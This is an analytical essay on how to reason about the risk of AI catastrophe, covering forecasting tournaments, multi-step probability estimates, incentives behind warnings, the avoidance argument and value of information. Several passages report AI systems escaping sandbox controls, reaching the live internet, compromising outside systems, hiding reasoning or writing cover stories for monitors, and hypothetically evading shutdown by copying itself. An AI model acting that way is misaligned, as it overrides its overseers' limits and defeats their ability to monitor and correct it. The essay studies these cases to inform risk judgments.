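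Some forecasts of catastrophe can be tested despite survivorship bias. In 1961 Bertrand Russell argued that nuclear weapons left three possibilities: extinction, a return to barbarism or a world government. A commenter on *Accuracy of arguments that are seen as ridiculous* points out that people could have survived in the last two. If Russell was right, survivors today should be living in one of them. We are not, so his argument was wrong, and survivorship bias doesn't explain its failure.

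Past survival is evidence about the dangers that people actually faced. During those 12,000 years, nobody shared the planet with machines more capable than humans, so the record is weak evidence about what such machines would do. Another century of survival would not settle much either. *The Extinction Tournament* asks which forecasters would turn out to have been right if AI has not killed us by 2100, those who gave a 3% chance that it would or those who gave 0.4%. The first group gave survival a 97% chance and the second 99.6%, so survival would favour the second group by less than 1.03 to 1.

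Failed prophecies may be better evidence about the prophets' reliability than about the likelihood of catastrophe, in which case it matters who made them. In a passage contributed to *Memetic Judo #1*, Will Petillo sets aside religious prophecies and considers warnings that many relevant experts supported. Petillo counts the fear that population would outgrow food as false, and the warnings about the ozone layer, climate change and nuclear war as true or probably true, with disaster averted or mostly averted because people acted. Petillo admits to listing these four from memory, and not all of them were predictions of extinction. Calling a warning "true but averted" also requires a judgment about what would have happened if people hadn't acted. The four cases are enough to show that expert warnings shouldn't be grouped with prophecies that derive a date from scripture, but they are far too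 little evidence to give a success rate.

Reassuring lists of technologies that people once feared have the same weakness. The investor Marc Andreessen has compared fear of AI to the ancient fear of fire, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, cited past alarm over writing, printing and trains in a public debate in 2023. *AI Risk and Survivorship Bias* objects that these technologies all turned out well. Airships never appear on such lists, though anyone who warned against carrying passengers in them was right. A commenter defends the optimists by arguing that engines also used to catch fire, and engineers made them safe by trial and error. That is a better argument than the list, but it applies to AI only if people survive the errors and can still correct them, which those who expect catastrophe deny.

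A fair test would collect predictions before anyone knew the results, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in 2022 with 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting events. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the questions had known answers. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change, which supports Bob's instincts. But on AI the forecasters had expected too little change. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so that July. Expecting little change may work well for most subjects but poorly for AI capabilities. The results are weaker evidence about catastrophe, because accuracy on the short-term questions had almost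 no correlation with beliefs about existential risk.

### Many steps and many routes

Multiplying the probabilities of several claims can also produce a low estimate of the risk. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) divides the argument for catastrophe into six claims, all of which must hold. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* responds to a blogger who reached 2.6% by multiplying the probabilities of five stages.

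The probability given to each step has to assume that all the earlier steps have happened, but people often judge each step separately. A teacher might think that a new student has an even chance of passing any one of ten exams. Multiplying ten halves puts the chance of passing all ten at less than one in a thousand. But if the teacher's only doubt is whether the student has studied, and a student who has studied will pass everything, the chance of ten passes is one half, because after the first pass the other nine are certain.

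Something similar can happen with AI. To judge whether a system could permanently disempower humanity, given that it has already resisted correction, we have to imagine a world in which it has defeated whatever precautions people took. In that world, the system is more likely to succeed at the next step than we would guess from today's conditions. It could also be less likely to succeed, for example if it took years of visible failures to reach that point and governments had used the time to prepare. A long list of stages is not a mistake in itself, though the reply to the blogger calls the 2.6% estimate a case of the "multi-stage fallacy". To show that the estimate is too low, a critic has to say which stage's probability should be higher and why.

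The product also covers only one route to catastrophe. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith, for whom every condition must hold, with Nate Soares, who thinks any one of several conditions would be enough for disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a paper from October 2026, adds the probability of permanent ruin that comes with a civilisation-scale catastrophe to the probability of permanent ruin without one, such as through a gradual loss of human power. Anyone who leaves out the second probability assumes it is zero. In the example with T, the 1% chance of catastrophe if T is false has to include every other route. If those routes added up to 10%, refuting T completely would still leave a 10% credence in catastrophe.

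Listing routes can mislead, just as listing steps can. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans into five categories, according to whether the killing is intended by states, institutions, individuals, AI itself or nobody. They point out that survival requires preventing all five. If each had a 5% chance and they were independent, the total would be about 23%. But if the same underlying failure would open all five routes at once, the total could be as low as 5%, just as the student's ten exams all depended on one question. Dividing the possibilities into more categories also doesn't make any of them more probable, so a critic can accept the whole taxonomy and still give each category a probability of one in ten thousand.

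### Who gains from alarm and who from reassurance

Few people can check these estimates themselves, so most rely on what others tell them. How much a warning should count depends on how much more likely the speaker would be to give it if the danger were real than if it were not.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 2% chance that some danger is real, and a researcher warns of it. If the researcher would give this warning 90% of the time when the danger is real and 10% of the time when it is not, the listener's estimate should rise to about 16%. But if warnings bring attention and donations, so that the researcher would give one 60% of the time even without any danger, the estimate should rise only to about 3%. If the researcher would have given the warning whether or not the danger was real, the estimate should stay at 2%. It should not fall, because a habit of raising false alarms is not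 evidence of safety.

The "ridiculous" argument includes a suspicion of this kind. Alice has a motive to persuade Bob however large the danger is. If it is small, she gains status or donations when he believes her, and if it is large, she gains a better chance of survival. Much of the discussion also takes place online, where bad news spreads easily, so even if every individual were honest, a reader would see a larger share of alarming claims than a fair sample contains.

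Commercial interest can make a reassurance weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a company spokesman would call a product safe 95% of the time if it were safe and 90% of the time if it were dangerous. His reassurance would tell listeners very little. A warning from him would be stronger evidence, since he is twice as likely to give one when the product is dangerous. Andreessen invests in technology companies and LeCun was working for one, so a listener has some reason to discount their reassurances. But an interest is only a possible cause of bias, and neither man's job shows how often he would have said the same thing without it.

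It is not even clear whether warnings of catastrophe help or hurt AI companies commercially. The same post notes that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru has theorised that belief in existential risk benefits these companies, because it encourages investors to pay to stay ahead. If so, a company's warning is closer to advertising than to an admission against its own interest. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model in 2026, some of the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters took this as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Someone who accepted Gebru's theory would have considered the decision much weaker evidence of that.

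Discounting an expert's estimate should leave us more ignorant, not more confident of the opposite. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) represents each expert's view with three numbers: the strength of the evidence for catastrophe, the strength of the evidence against it, and ignorance. An expert who puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% and claims to know everything relevant gets 0.2, 0.8 and 0. An analyst who considers that expert only 30% reliable multiplies the first two numbers by 0.3 and assigns the remainder to ignorance, which gives 0.06, 0.24 and 0.7.

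Lohn applies the same method to two groups from an earlier study, sceptics who put the chance of AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.1% and a worried group who put it at 25%. Both groups could see the same strength of evidence for catastrophe, 0.0005. The sceptics would reach their estimate if they also saw strong evidence against it (0.4995), and the worried group would reach theirs if they saw almost none (0.0015) and regarded nearly everything else as unknown. Nobody asked the groups for these numbers, so they may disagree for other reasons. But the possibility is a reason to ask sceptics for evidence that catastrophe will *not* happen, as well as for their opinion of the arguments that it will.

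### Testing for badness with a welcome outcome

A low credence can have respectable grounds, so we can't tell from the number alone whether someone reached it out of dread. One test is to replace the catastrophe with something wonderful and keep the rest the same. Let W be a theory that gives AI a 50% chance of ending all infectious disease, with a 1% chance if W is false. W has the same starting credence as T, the same number of steps, experiments of the same quality and the same division among experts. Someone who would go to 40% for W but stays at 2% for T is treating them differently because one outcome is good and the other bad.

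The test does not show which of the two credences is mistaken, since the person may be too sceptical of T or too ready to believe W. It also applies to people who fear AI. Anyone who readily accepts T but dismisses W as hype, on equal evidence, is treating a claim's badness as evidence for it.

It is hard to make the two cases equal. People work towards cures and try to avoid catastrophes, which may justify different starting credences. Someone might also want to check a frightening claim more thoroughly before acting on it, but that is a decision about how much to investigate, not a lower credence. A person who gives different answers for T and W should be able to name such a difference between the cases, one that would still matter if the good and bad outcomes were swapped.

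The case for large benefits from AI and the case for catastrophe sometimes share a premise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* includes a ten-year rise in life expectancy among the possible benefits of rapid progress. The institute's higher figure for an AI-related disaster also assumes rapid progress. A person can consistently think that rapid progress is more likely to lead to longer lives than to disaster. But they can't accept rapid progress as likely when discussing medicine and then dismiss it as science fiction when discussing catastrophe.

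The same test applies to Bob's reasons for doubting Alice, which also count against a company's promise to end disease. Films are full of miracle cures, clever theories in medicine often fail, companies that promise cures have something to sell, and curing every disease would take many uncertain steps. If Bob finds these points decisive against Alice but forgets them when he hears that promise, they are not the reason his credence in catastrophe is low.

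## Whether the wish to avoid catastrophe makes it less likely

How bad an outcome would be can affect how likely it is, provided that people are able to prevent it. Nobody can stop the sun from burning out, so our dread of that has no effect on when it will happen. But a city that dreads floods may build a wall, and the wall makes a ruinous flood less likely. Someone who doubts AI catastrophe can reason in the same way:

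1. AI catastrophe would be terrible for everyone, including the people who build AI.
2. Those people will see it coming and try to prevent it.
3. They have a good chance of succeeding.
4. So it is less likely than it would be if nobody reacted.

This avoidance argument and the negative appeal to consequences both start from how terrible a catastrophe would be. But the avoidance argument's second and third steps are claims about what people will notice and do, and evidence can count for or against them. To find out which argument a speaker is making, we can ask whether they would think catastrophe more likely if they learned that nobody would notice the danger in time, as anyone relying on the avoidance argument would have to.

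### "You just don't build it"

Yann LeCun made a well-known version of the argument at a press event in Paris in June 2023. He called the idea that AI gravely threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous", although he had no doubt that machines would eventually outsmart people. He said they would still run in a data centre with an off switch, and that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it", as Taylor reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (2023). On Twitter that year he said the worst that could happen was that engineers would fail to make such systems safe and so would not deploy them.

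The Paris remark covers only dangers that the builders recognise, while the Twitter remark drops that condition. Taken literally, the Twitter remark implies that the risk is zero, because it leaves out builders who wrongly believe that a system is safe.

LeCun argues from aviation that builders will recognise the danger. Nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, because nobody had invented one, yet engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he rejected the idea that a superintelligent system would escape as soon as someone switched it on. He compared that scenario to building the first transatlantic jet, skipping the tests, and sending it over the ocean with a thousand people on board, which "would be stupid". If engineers develop AI as they developed jets, testing each small step, they should get many warnings before anything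 irreversible happens.

The analogy holds as long as tests on today's systems show how future systems will behave. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that being true, but it is less confident than LeCun. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), the company proposes that developers should have to document the safety of their most advanced training runs before continuing them. It wants these documents to become "safety cases", the structured, evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use. But it admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

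### Sleepwalk bias

In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, Schubert (2016) offers a more general reason to expect people to react. He argues that forecasters often underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster. He calls this tendency sleepwalk bias, because the forecaster assumes that people will sleepwalk into disaster. Marx, for example, predicted that the ruling classes would fail to act to avert a bloody revolution. Others made the same mistake about shortages of natural resources and about Y2K, the fault in how older computers stored dates.

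He suggests two causes: extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it, and people confuse predictions with warnings. A prediction is what the speaker would bet on, while a warning describes what will happen unless someone acts. A speaker who expects people to act can, without contradiction, warn of a 30% risk if nobody does and bet on a much smaller one. A listener who takes the warning for a prediction will be too pessimistic.

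Commenters on the post named disasters that people did sleepwalk into. Diplomats had more than a month to prevent the First World War. Before the financial crisis of 2008, traders could tell themselves that the authorities had already dealt with the danger. Schubert replied that he was making a claim about averages, namely that people expect sleepwalking more often than it occurs. Testing this would require a representative sample of past warnings, which one commenter pointed out is hard to collect. Without one, sleepwalk bias remains a plausible conjecture supported by some well-chosen examples.

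Prompted by these comments, Schubert added a list of circumstances that make sleepwalking more likely:

- The catastrophe arrives too fast for anyone to react.
- People can't tell whether it is really coming.
- They can see it, but more immediate concerns seem more important.
- Those who would have to act are in conflict, or each hopes that others will bear the burden.
- The problem turns out to be technically harder than people thought.

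Schubert named advanced AI as a possible example of the second. He also thought that forecasters do too little to separate cases where sleepwalking is plausible from cases where it is not. Anyone who applies his idea to AI therefore has to check AI against the list, since an average over revolutions, oil shortages and computer bugs is weak evidence about a case that may have several of these features. Schubert regarded the bias as a reason to be somewhat less worried, but he warned against cutting back efforts to prevent catastrophe because of it.

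### Checkpoints before and after superintelligence

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turn remarks like LeCun's into a formal argument. They call it the checkpoints for intervention argument and assess it alongside two others, including the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. It grants for the sake of discussion that people might one day build a superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly everything, with goals that conflict with ours. Before it could destroy humanity, people would have to pass a series of checkpoints:

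- They decide whether to build it.
- They decide whether to give up control of the energy, chips and other resources it depends on.
- They decide whether to automate the whole economy.
- They decide whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction.
- They can shut it down if it becomes threatening.

People can intervene at each checkpoint, so they can prevent the catastrophe. The psychologist Steven Pinker described the first checkpoint as "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, relied on the last in 2016, when he asked whether humans wouldn't notice that an AI was exterminating them and turn the computers off. By 2023 Schmidt himself was warning of existential risk, mainly from malicious use.

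The argument's conclusion is about what people are able to do. Concluding that catastrophe is unlikely also requires the premise that people would use their opportunities. Every driver is able to stop at a red light, but to estimate the number of accidents we need to know how often they do.

Swoboda and colleagues argue that the last four of the five checkpoints are likely to fail together, because all of them come after the superintelligence exists. It could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people, hack into networks, and hide copies of itself elsewhere if it foresaw a shutdown. If each checkpoint gave people an independent 50% chance of stopping the catastrophe, it would get past all five only about 3% of the time. If the last four are worthless, that figure rises to 50%.

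Much of this follows from the definition, since a system that outperforms humans at nearly everything would also be better at evading a shutdown than they would be at carrying one out. But the first AI that tries to resist control might be much less capable than that. People might then catch it at one of the later checkpoints, and they would have good reason to take the next such AI more seriously.

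Swoboda and colleagues think the first checkpoint is more promising, but they find two unstated assumptions in it. One is that people can recognise when they are about to build something dangerous. New abilities have appeared in AI models without warning, and methods for looking inside a model can produce explanations that are plausible but wrong. The other is that everyone who could build it will cooperate to avoid building it. In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in developing powerful AI, but no leading company paused. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that these companies are unlikely to act responsibly when more is at stake. The response to the letter is a weak test of the avoidance argument, because the argument is that developers will stop when they see a danger, and a company that saw none in its 2023 models had no reason to stop.

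### How far a reaction lowers the risk

Let *r* be the risk if nobody reacts, *w* the chance of a warning in time, and *s* the chance that the developer then stops. Catastrophe is avoided only if both happen, so the remaining risk is

*r* × (1 − *w* × *s*).

Suppose the risk of catastrophe if nobody acts to avoid it (*r*) is 30%, the chance of a warning (*w*) is 80%, and the chance that a warning leads to a stop (*s*) is 70%. The chance of a warning followed by a stop is then 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, and the remaining risk is 0.3 × 0.44, or about 13%. On these invented figures, accounting for avoidance cuts the estimated risk by more than half, and anyone who ignores it will be too pessimistic.

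Now suppose that five developers are close to building the dangerous system and that any one of them could cause the catastrophe, so all five have to stop to prevent it. If each decides independently and is 70% likely to stop, the chance that all five do is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The table shows how the risk changes in this and some other cases.

| Situation | Timely warning | All stop after a warning | Remaining risk |
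|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | 80% | 70% | 13% |
| Five developers deciding independently | 80% | 17% | 26% |
| Five developers bound by a single decision | 80% | 70% | 13% |
| One developer, with a danger that is harder to see | 50% | 70% | 20% |

Without an agreement, the risk would come back down to 13% only if each of the five developers were about 93% likely to stop. Real decisions are not independent. A frightening accident might persuade all five to stop at once, but a developer might speed up on hearing that a rival has stopped, because there is more to gain from being first.

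The argument depends on the danger being visible in time, or *w* will be low. Even if every developer were certain to stop after a warning, the 20% chance of no warning would leave a risk of 6%. The chance of a warning also has to apply to the dangerous cases. A company's monitors might catch nearly all the faults it knows about, but that figure doesn't measure how well they catch faults it has never discovered, and those may be the ones that lead to catastrophe.

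*The people who can stop have to bear enough of the harm from a catastrophe*, or *s* will be low. Suppose a company would gain 10 units by going ahead and lose 100 in a catastrophe, while the world would lose 10,000. A purely self-interested company would stop only if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above 10%. For the world, going ahead is a bad bet if the chance is above 0.1%. If the chance is between those two figures, the company's owners could see the danger, sincerely dread it, and still go ahead.

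*Those people must also be able to coordinate.* In the table, binding the five developers to a single decision halves the risk without making any of them more cautious.

The 30% is the risk if nobody reacts, but most published estimates, including the Forecasting Research Institute's, are about what will actually happen, so a careful forecaster has already allowed for people's reactions. Lowering such an estimate because people will react would count the same reactions twice.

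### The evidence from 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed its own work, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons. The first was that during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models had got past the controls that isolated them and compromised some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though no one had told them to target it. The second was early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI classes as critical. The company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards by trial and error, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

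A second breach followed on 20 September. An AI agent in training was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filter and reached the live internet. OpenAI admitted that its safety case had assumed the model could not do this, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models. It also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*.

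In 2023 LeCun had no evidence as good as this case, in which a company in a fiercely competitive market held back a product and stopped training because it had seen its own systems misbehave. But the breaches had already happened when OpenAI responded, and they had done little damage. Withholding the models from deployment would not have prevented either breach, because both happened inside the company before any release. And pausing for eleven days to repair a filter is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a system for good, which LeCun's argument would require if nobody could make the system safe.

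The evidence on whether people would see a danger in time is mixed. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the September breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* that by November it could halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This is the kind of improvement through testing that one would expect from LeCun's aviation analogy.

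A faster switch helps only if somebody knows when to use it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Developers have relied on reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If AI models, unlike jets, behave differently when engineers are watching, a good test result is weaker evidence of safety, and warnings could become rarer as the systems become more dangerous.

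According to Mills, many employees no longer believe that their companies can safely release their strongest models, and some want to stop training new ones. Employees also said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. The sources are anonymous, worried employees are probably more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones, and "many" could be a small share of the staff. Still, their fear is partly what the avoidance argument predicts, since people close to the danger have noticed it and want to act. But they don't have the power to decide, and the executives who do also have the most to gain from a release. OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that executives don't always choose to release. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

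There is the least evidence of coordination, since each pause was one company's decision about its own models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among the leading developers, together with government measures to change their incentives and help them monitor one another, but leaves the detailed proposals for later. Elsewhere OpenAI says it will press for international standards on when development should slow or stop. A company would have less need of such standards if it were confident that its own caution would prevent a catastrophe.

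Someone might reasonably conclude from these events that a developer who sees a serious danger is 90% likely to stop, but that hidden reasoning has reduced the chance of a timely warning to 50%. If the risk again starts at 30%, it would fall to about 17% with one developer and 21% with five deciding independently. Another reader could weigh the same events differently, but anyone who updates on them is correctly treating the avoidance argument as a claim about how people behave.

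### Forecasts that change what happens

If people react to danger, they may also react to forecasts of it. A forecast is self-defeating if people's belief in it makes it less accurate. Suppose that governments will impose strict controls if forecasters put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more, and will otherwise do nothing. The risk is 2% with the controls and 30% without them. Any public forecast that governments believe will then be wrong, because a forecast of 10% or more leads to a risk of 2% and a lower forecast leads to a risk of 30%.

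Reactions are usually more gradual than this, so an accurate forecast may exist. If a 30% risk falls by half a point for every percentage point in the forecast, a forecast of 30% lowers the risk to 15% and is wrong, but a forecast of 20% lowers it to 20% and is correct. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a blog post that builds on Schubert's, recommends conditional predictions instead. In the example with governments, a forecaster could say that the risk is 30% without controls and 2% with them, and both figures would stay correct whatever the governments did.

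If people act on a warning and the disaster doesn't happen, the warning may still have been right, as Petillo said of the warnings about the ozone layer. But forecasters can use this to excuse any failed prediction, so they should have to show that people acted and that the action plausibly made the difference.

Schubert notes that reassurance can also defeat itself. The avoidance argument is most accurate when the people who could prevent a catastrophe don't rely on it. If it convinced the single developer in the earlier example that others would deal with any danger, and this halved the developer's chance of stopping from 70% to 35%, the risk would rise from 13% to about 22%.

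A forecast is self-fulfilling if believing it makes it more likely to come true. In a bank run, for example, customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Similarly, each AI developer may refuse to stop because it expects the others to continue, which gives the others the same reason to continue.

### When models learn from warnings about AI

Forecasts about AI, unlike forecasts about floods, could also be self-fulfilling. Language models learn from text that includes stories, articles and research about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model might pick up from this text how an AI is expected to behave.

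In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI behaving badly or well affects how models behave. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of such text. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave more often in tests. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. The differences shrank but did not disappear after the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

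Because the researchers controlled the training text, the experiment is good evidence that such text can affect a model's behaviour. It is much weaker evidence about catastrophe, because the models were small by the standards of 2026 and choosing a bad answer in a test is very different from escaping human control. The experiment also does not show the overall effect of public warnings, which may make models behave worse but may also lead developers to test them more carefully.

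If warnings of AI catastrophe teach AI systems to behave in the way the warnings describe, they make catastrophe more likely. A critic cannot use this effect, however large, as a reason to disbelieve the warnings, because it is a reason to raise one's credence in catastrophe, if only slightly. The effect may still be a good reason to act differently. Developers could remove some of the alarming text from their training data, or add more examples of AI behaving well, without anyone having to stop discussing the danger or understate it.

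## High stakes as a reason to check more carefully

Someone who dreads AI catastrophe has a good reason to find out how likely it is. The dread is not evidence either way, but the more a person could lose by deciding wrongly, the more effort it is usually worth putting into the decision. Decision theory gives a way to calculate how much effort is worthwhile.

### What a test is worth

Suppose a company thinks there is a 5% chance that its new AI system contains a dangerous fault. If the fault is there and the company does nothing, the loss will be 100. A precaution costing 10 would prevent the loss. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.05 × 100, or 5, which is less than the 10 the precaution costs, so without further information the company should do nothing.

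Now suppose the company can run a test first. The test detects the fault 90% of the time when it is present, and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when it is not.

| Result | Chance of this result | Credence in the fault afterwards | Expected loss from doing nothing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 14% | 32% | 32 | Pay 10 for the precaution |
| No alarm | 86% | 0.6% | 0.6 | Do nothing |

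The expected cost is now 0.14 × 10 for the precautions plus 0.005 × 100 for the faults that the test misses, or 1.9. The test saves 3.1 on average. This saving is the test's value of information, or how much better the company's decision is expected to be with the test than without it. De Neufville explains in *Information Collection*, a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that a test helps people avoid bad choices and take advantage of good ones, and that it is worth running if this benefit exceeds its cost. De Neufville calculates the benefit by taking the best decision for each possible result, weighting its value by the chance of that result, and subtracting the value of the best decision without the test.

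If the loss is only 10, the company's credence before the test is still 5%, but the test is worth nothing. An alarm would still raise the credence to 32%, but the expected loss would then be 3.2, less than the price of the precaution. The company would skip the precaution whatever the result, so it has no reason to pay for the test.

But higher stakes do not always justify more checking. If the loss is 10,000, even a clean result leaves an expected loss of about 58, which is more than the precaution costs, so the company should take the precaution without waiting for the test. With these error rates, the test is useful only if the loss is between about 3 and 172 times the cost of the precaution. A call for more research can be a mistake when the possible loss is very large and the precaution is cheap.

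The company's credence after the test, averaged over the two results, is still 5%, because a small chance of a large rise balances a large chance of a small fall. So nobody can expect an honest check to lower their credence on average. Someone who is sure, before looking into AI catastrophe, that the result will be reassuring either has a lower credence than they admit or is not planning an honest check.

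A person who treats how terrible a fault would be as evidence that it doesn't exist will also check too little. Suppose dread lowers the company's credence in the fault from 5% to 0.5%. An alarm would then raise it to only about 4%, for an expected loss of about 4, and the company would ignore the alarm. It would therefore see no value in running the test, whose actual value is 3.1.

### How much evidence is enough

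High stakes also affect how strong the evidence has to be before people act on it. As Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should want to be surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever considered the question in those terms.

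In the example of the AI system, the company should take the precaution if its credence is above 10 ÷ 100, or 10%. If the loss were 1,000, the threshold would be 1%. A company with a credence of 5% should therefore take the precaution in the second case but not in the first, even though its evidence is the same in both.

The philosopher Carl Hempel later used the term "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. He held that value judgments are not evidence for or against a hypothesis and matter only in setting the rule for accepting it. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000), the philosopher Heather Douglas agrees that values have no direct place in an argument about what is true. Inductive risk therefore does not justify the negative appeal to consequences.

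Richard Jeffrey wanted to keep such value judgments out of the scientist's job, and he objected to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956). His example is the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The evidence might be good enough for a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys but too weak for a doctor who wants to inoculate children. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all will serve one of them badly. Jeffrey thought the scientist should give both a probability and let each decide what to do.

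Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% accepts the hypothesis that it is 5%, and so still makes a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that it is not a scientist's job to accept that hypothesis or any other. But he admitted that his own view faced great difficulties. It needed a satisfactory theory of probability, which did not exist, and it did not resemble ordinary science, since textbooks present the laws of electrodynamics without giving their probabilities.

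Douglas gives two further reasons why scientists cannot leave the consequences of error to others. The public treats what they say as authoritative, and they make many uncertain judgments before anyone else sees a result. Her main example is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, which regulators used to set limits on dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers at least three times and reported different numbers of tumours. In the last review, which the paper industry requested, seven experts could not agree and settled the classifications by majority vote. Calling every borderline growth harmless could leave the public with too little protection, while calling them all cancerous could impose needless costs on industry. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics were right about Rudner's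 original argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments.

Jeffrey's advice suits anyone who publishes a forecast about AI. An expert who puts the risk of catastrophe at 3% and tells a reporter that there is no danger has decided for readers, without telling them, that 3% is low enough to ignore. But a probability does not show how the expert handled the borderline cases behind it. For example, someone testing an AI model may have to decide whether odd behaviour was an attempt to evade control or an ordinary bug. Reporting both the probability and the rule used for doubtful cases would partly satisfy both philosophers.

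The philosopher Huw Price (2023) makes a similar argument about AI in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. He holds that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He criticises a *Nature* editorial that called talk of existential risk from AI "fearmongering". Price takes no side on how large the risk is, but he says *Nature* could not have had the expertise to dismiss it with the certainty that such high stakes require.

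He also warns against disrespecting messengers because one dislikes their message, citing the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied the seals in its booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by the recommendation to delay. NASA launched anyway, the seals failed, and all seven crew members died.

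Price's principle works well as a rule about what to investigate, but "taking a risk seriously" can mean anything from reading a paper to halting an industry. A very small probability may justify the first but not the second, because the threshold depends on the downsides of the response as well as on the possible loss. Price suggests commercial aviation, with about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper bound on the risk we should accept from AI that threatens the species. Someone who wanted to enforce that standard by stopping AI development would still have to weigh the downsides of stopping against the risk it removes.

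### Checking only the unwelcome side

Careful checking can produce a biased belief if people check only the arguments they dislike, and psychologists have found in experiments that people tend to do this. Suppose there are 100 arguments that AI catastrophe is likely and 100 that it is not, and that 30 on each side are flawed. A reader who hopes there will be no catastrophe checks only the arguments that it is likely. The reader catches 20 of the 30 flawed arguments but wrongly discards 7 of the 70 sound ones.

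| | Catastrophe is likely | Catastrophe is unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Sound arguments kept | 63 | 70 |
| Flawed arguments kept | 10 | 30 |
| Total kept | 73 | 100 |

The two sides were equally good, but the reader now sees 100 arguments on one side and 73 on the other. Of the 27 rejections, 20 were correct, so the reader could defend those in public and would probably feel rigorous. A perfect critic who checked only one side would also get a misleading total, of 100 to 70.

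Repeated checking makes this worse, because someone who keeps looking until they find a reason to reject an argument can eventually reject nearly anything. Suppose the reader checks the surviving unwelcome arguments four more times, with the same error rates and independent mistakes each time. Almost all the flawed ones will be gone, but only about 41 of the 70 sound ones will remain.

High stakes do not by themselves justify this extra scrutiny of frightening arguments, because the stakes apply to the whole question, and a mistake in a reassuring argument can do just as much damage. In the company's case, wrongly believing in the fault would waste 10 on a precaution, whereas wrongly believing in safety would lose 100, so the reassuring arguments need the harder check. If the proposed precaution would sacrifice as much as a halt to AI development, mistakes in the alarming arguments also do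 great damage, and both sides need close attention.

To check fairly, the reader should decide beforehand what counts as a flaw and when to stop looking, and apply the same rules to both sides. Checking all 200 arguments this way would leave 73 on each side. If one side's arguments were worse, a fair check would discard more of them. A reader who has time to check only one side should assume that the other contains about as many flaws, unless they have reason to think it better or worse. After rejecting 27 of the arguments for catastrophe, they should not treat all 100 unchecked arguments against it as if they had passed.

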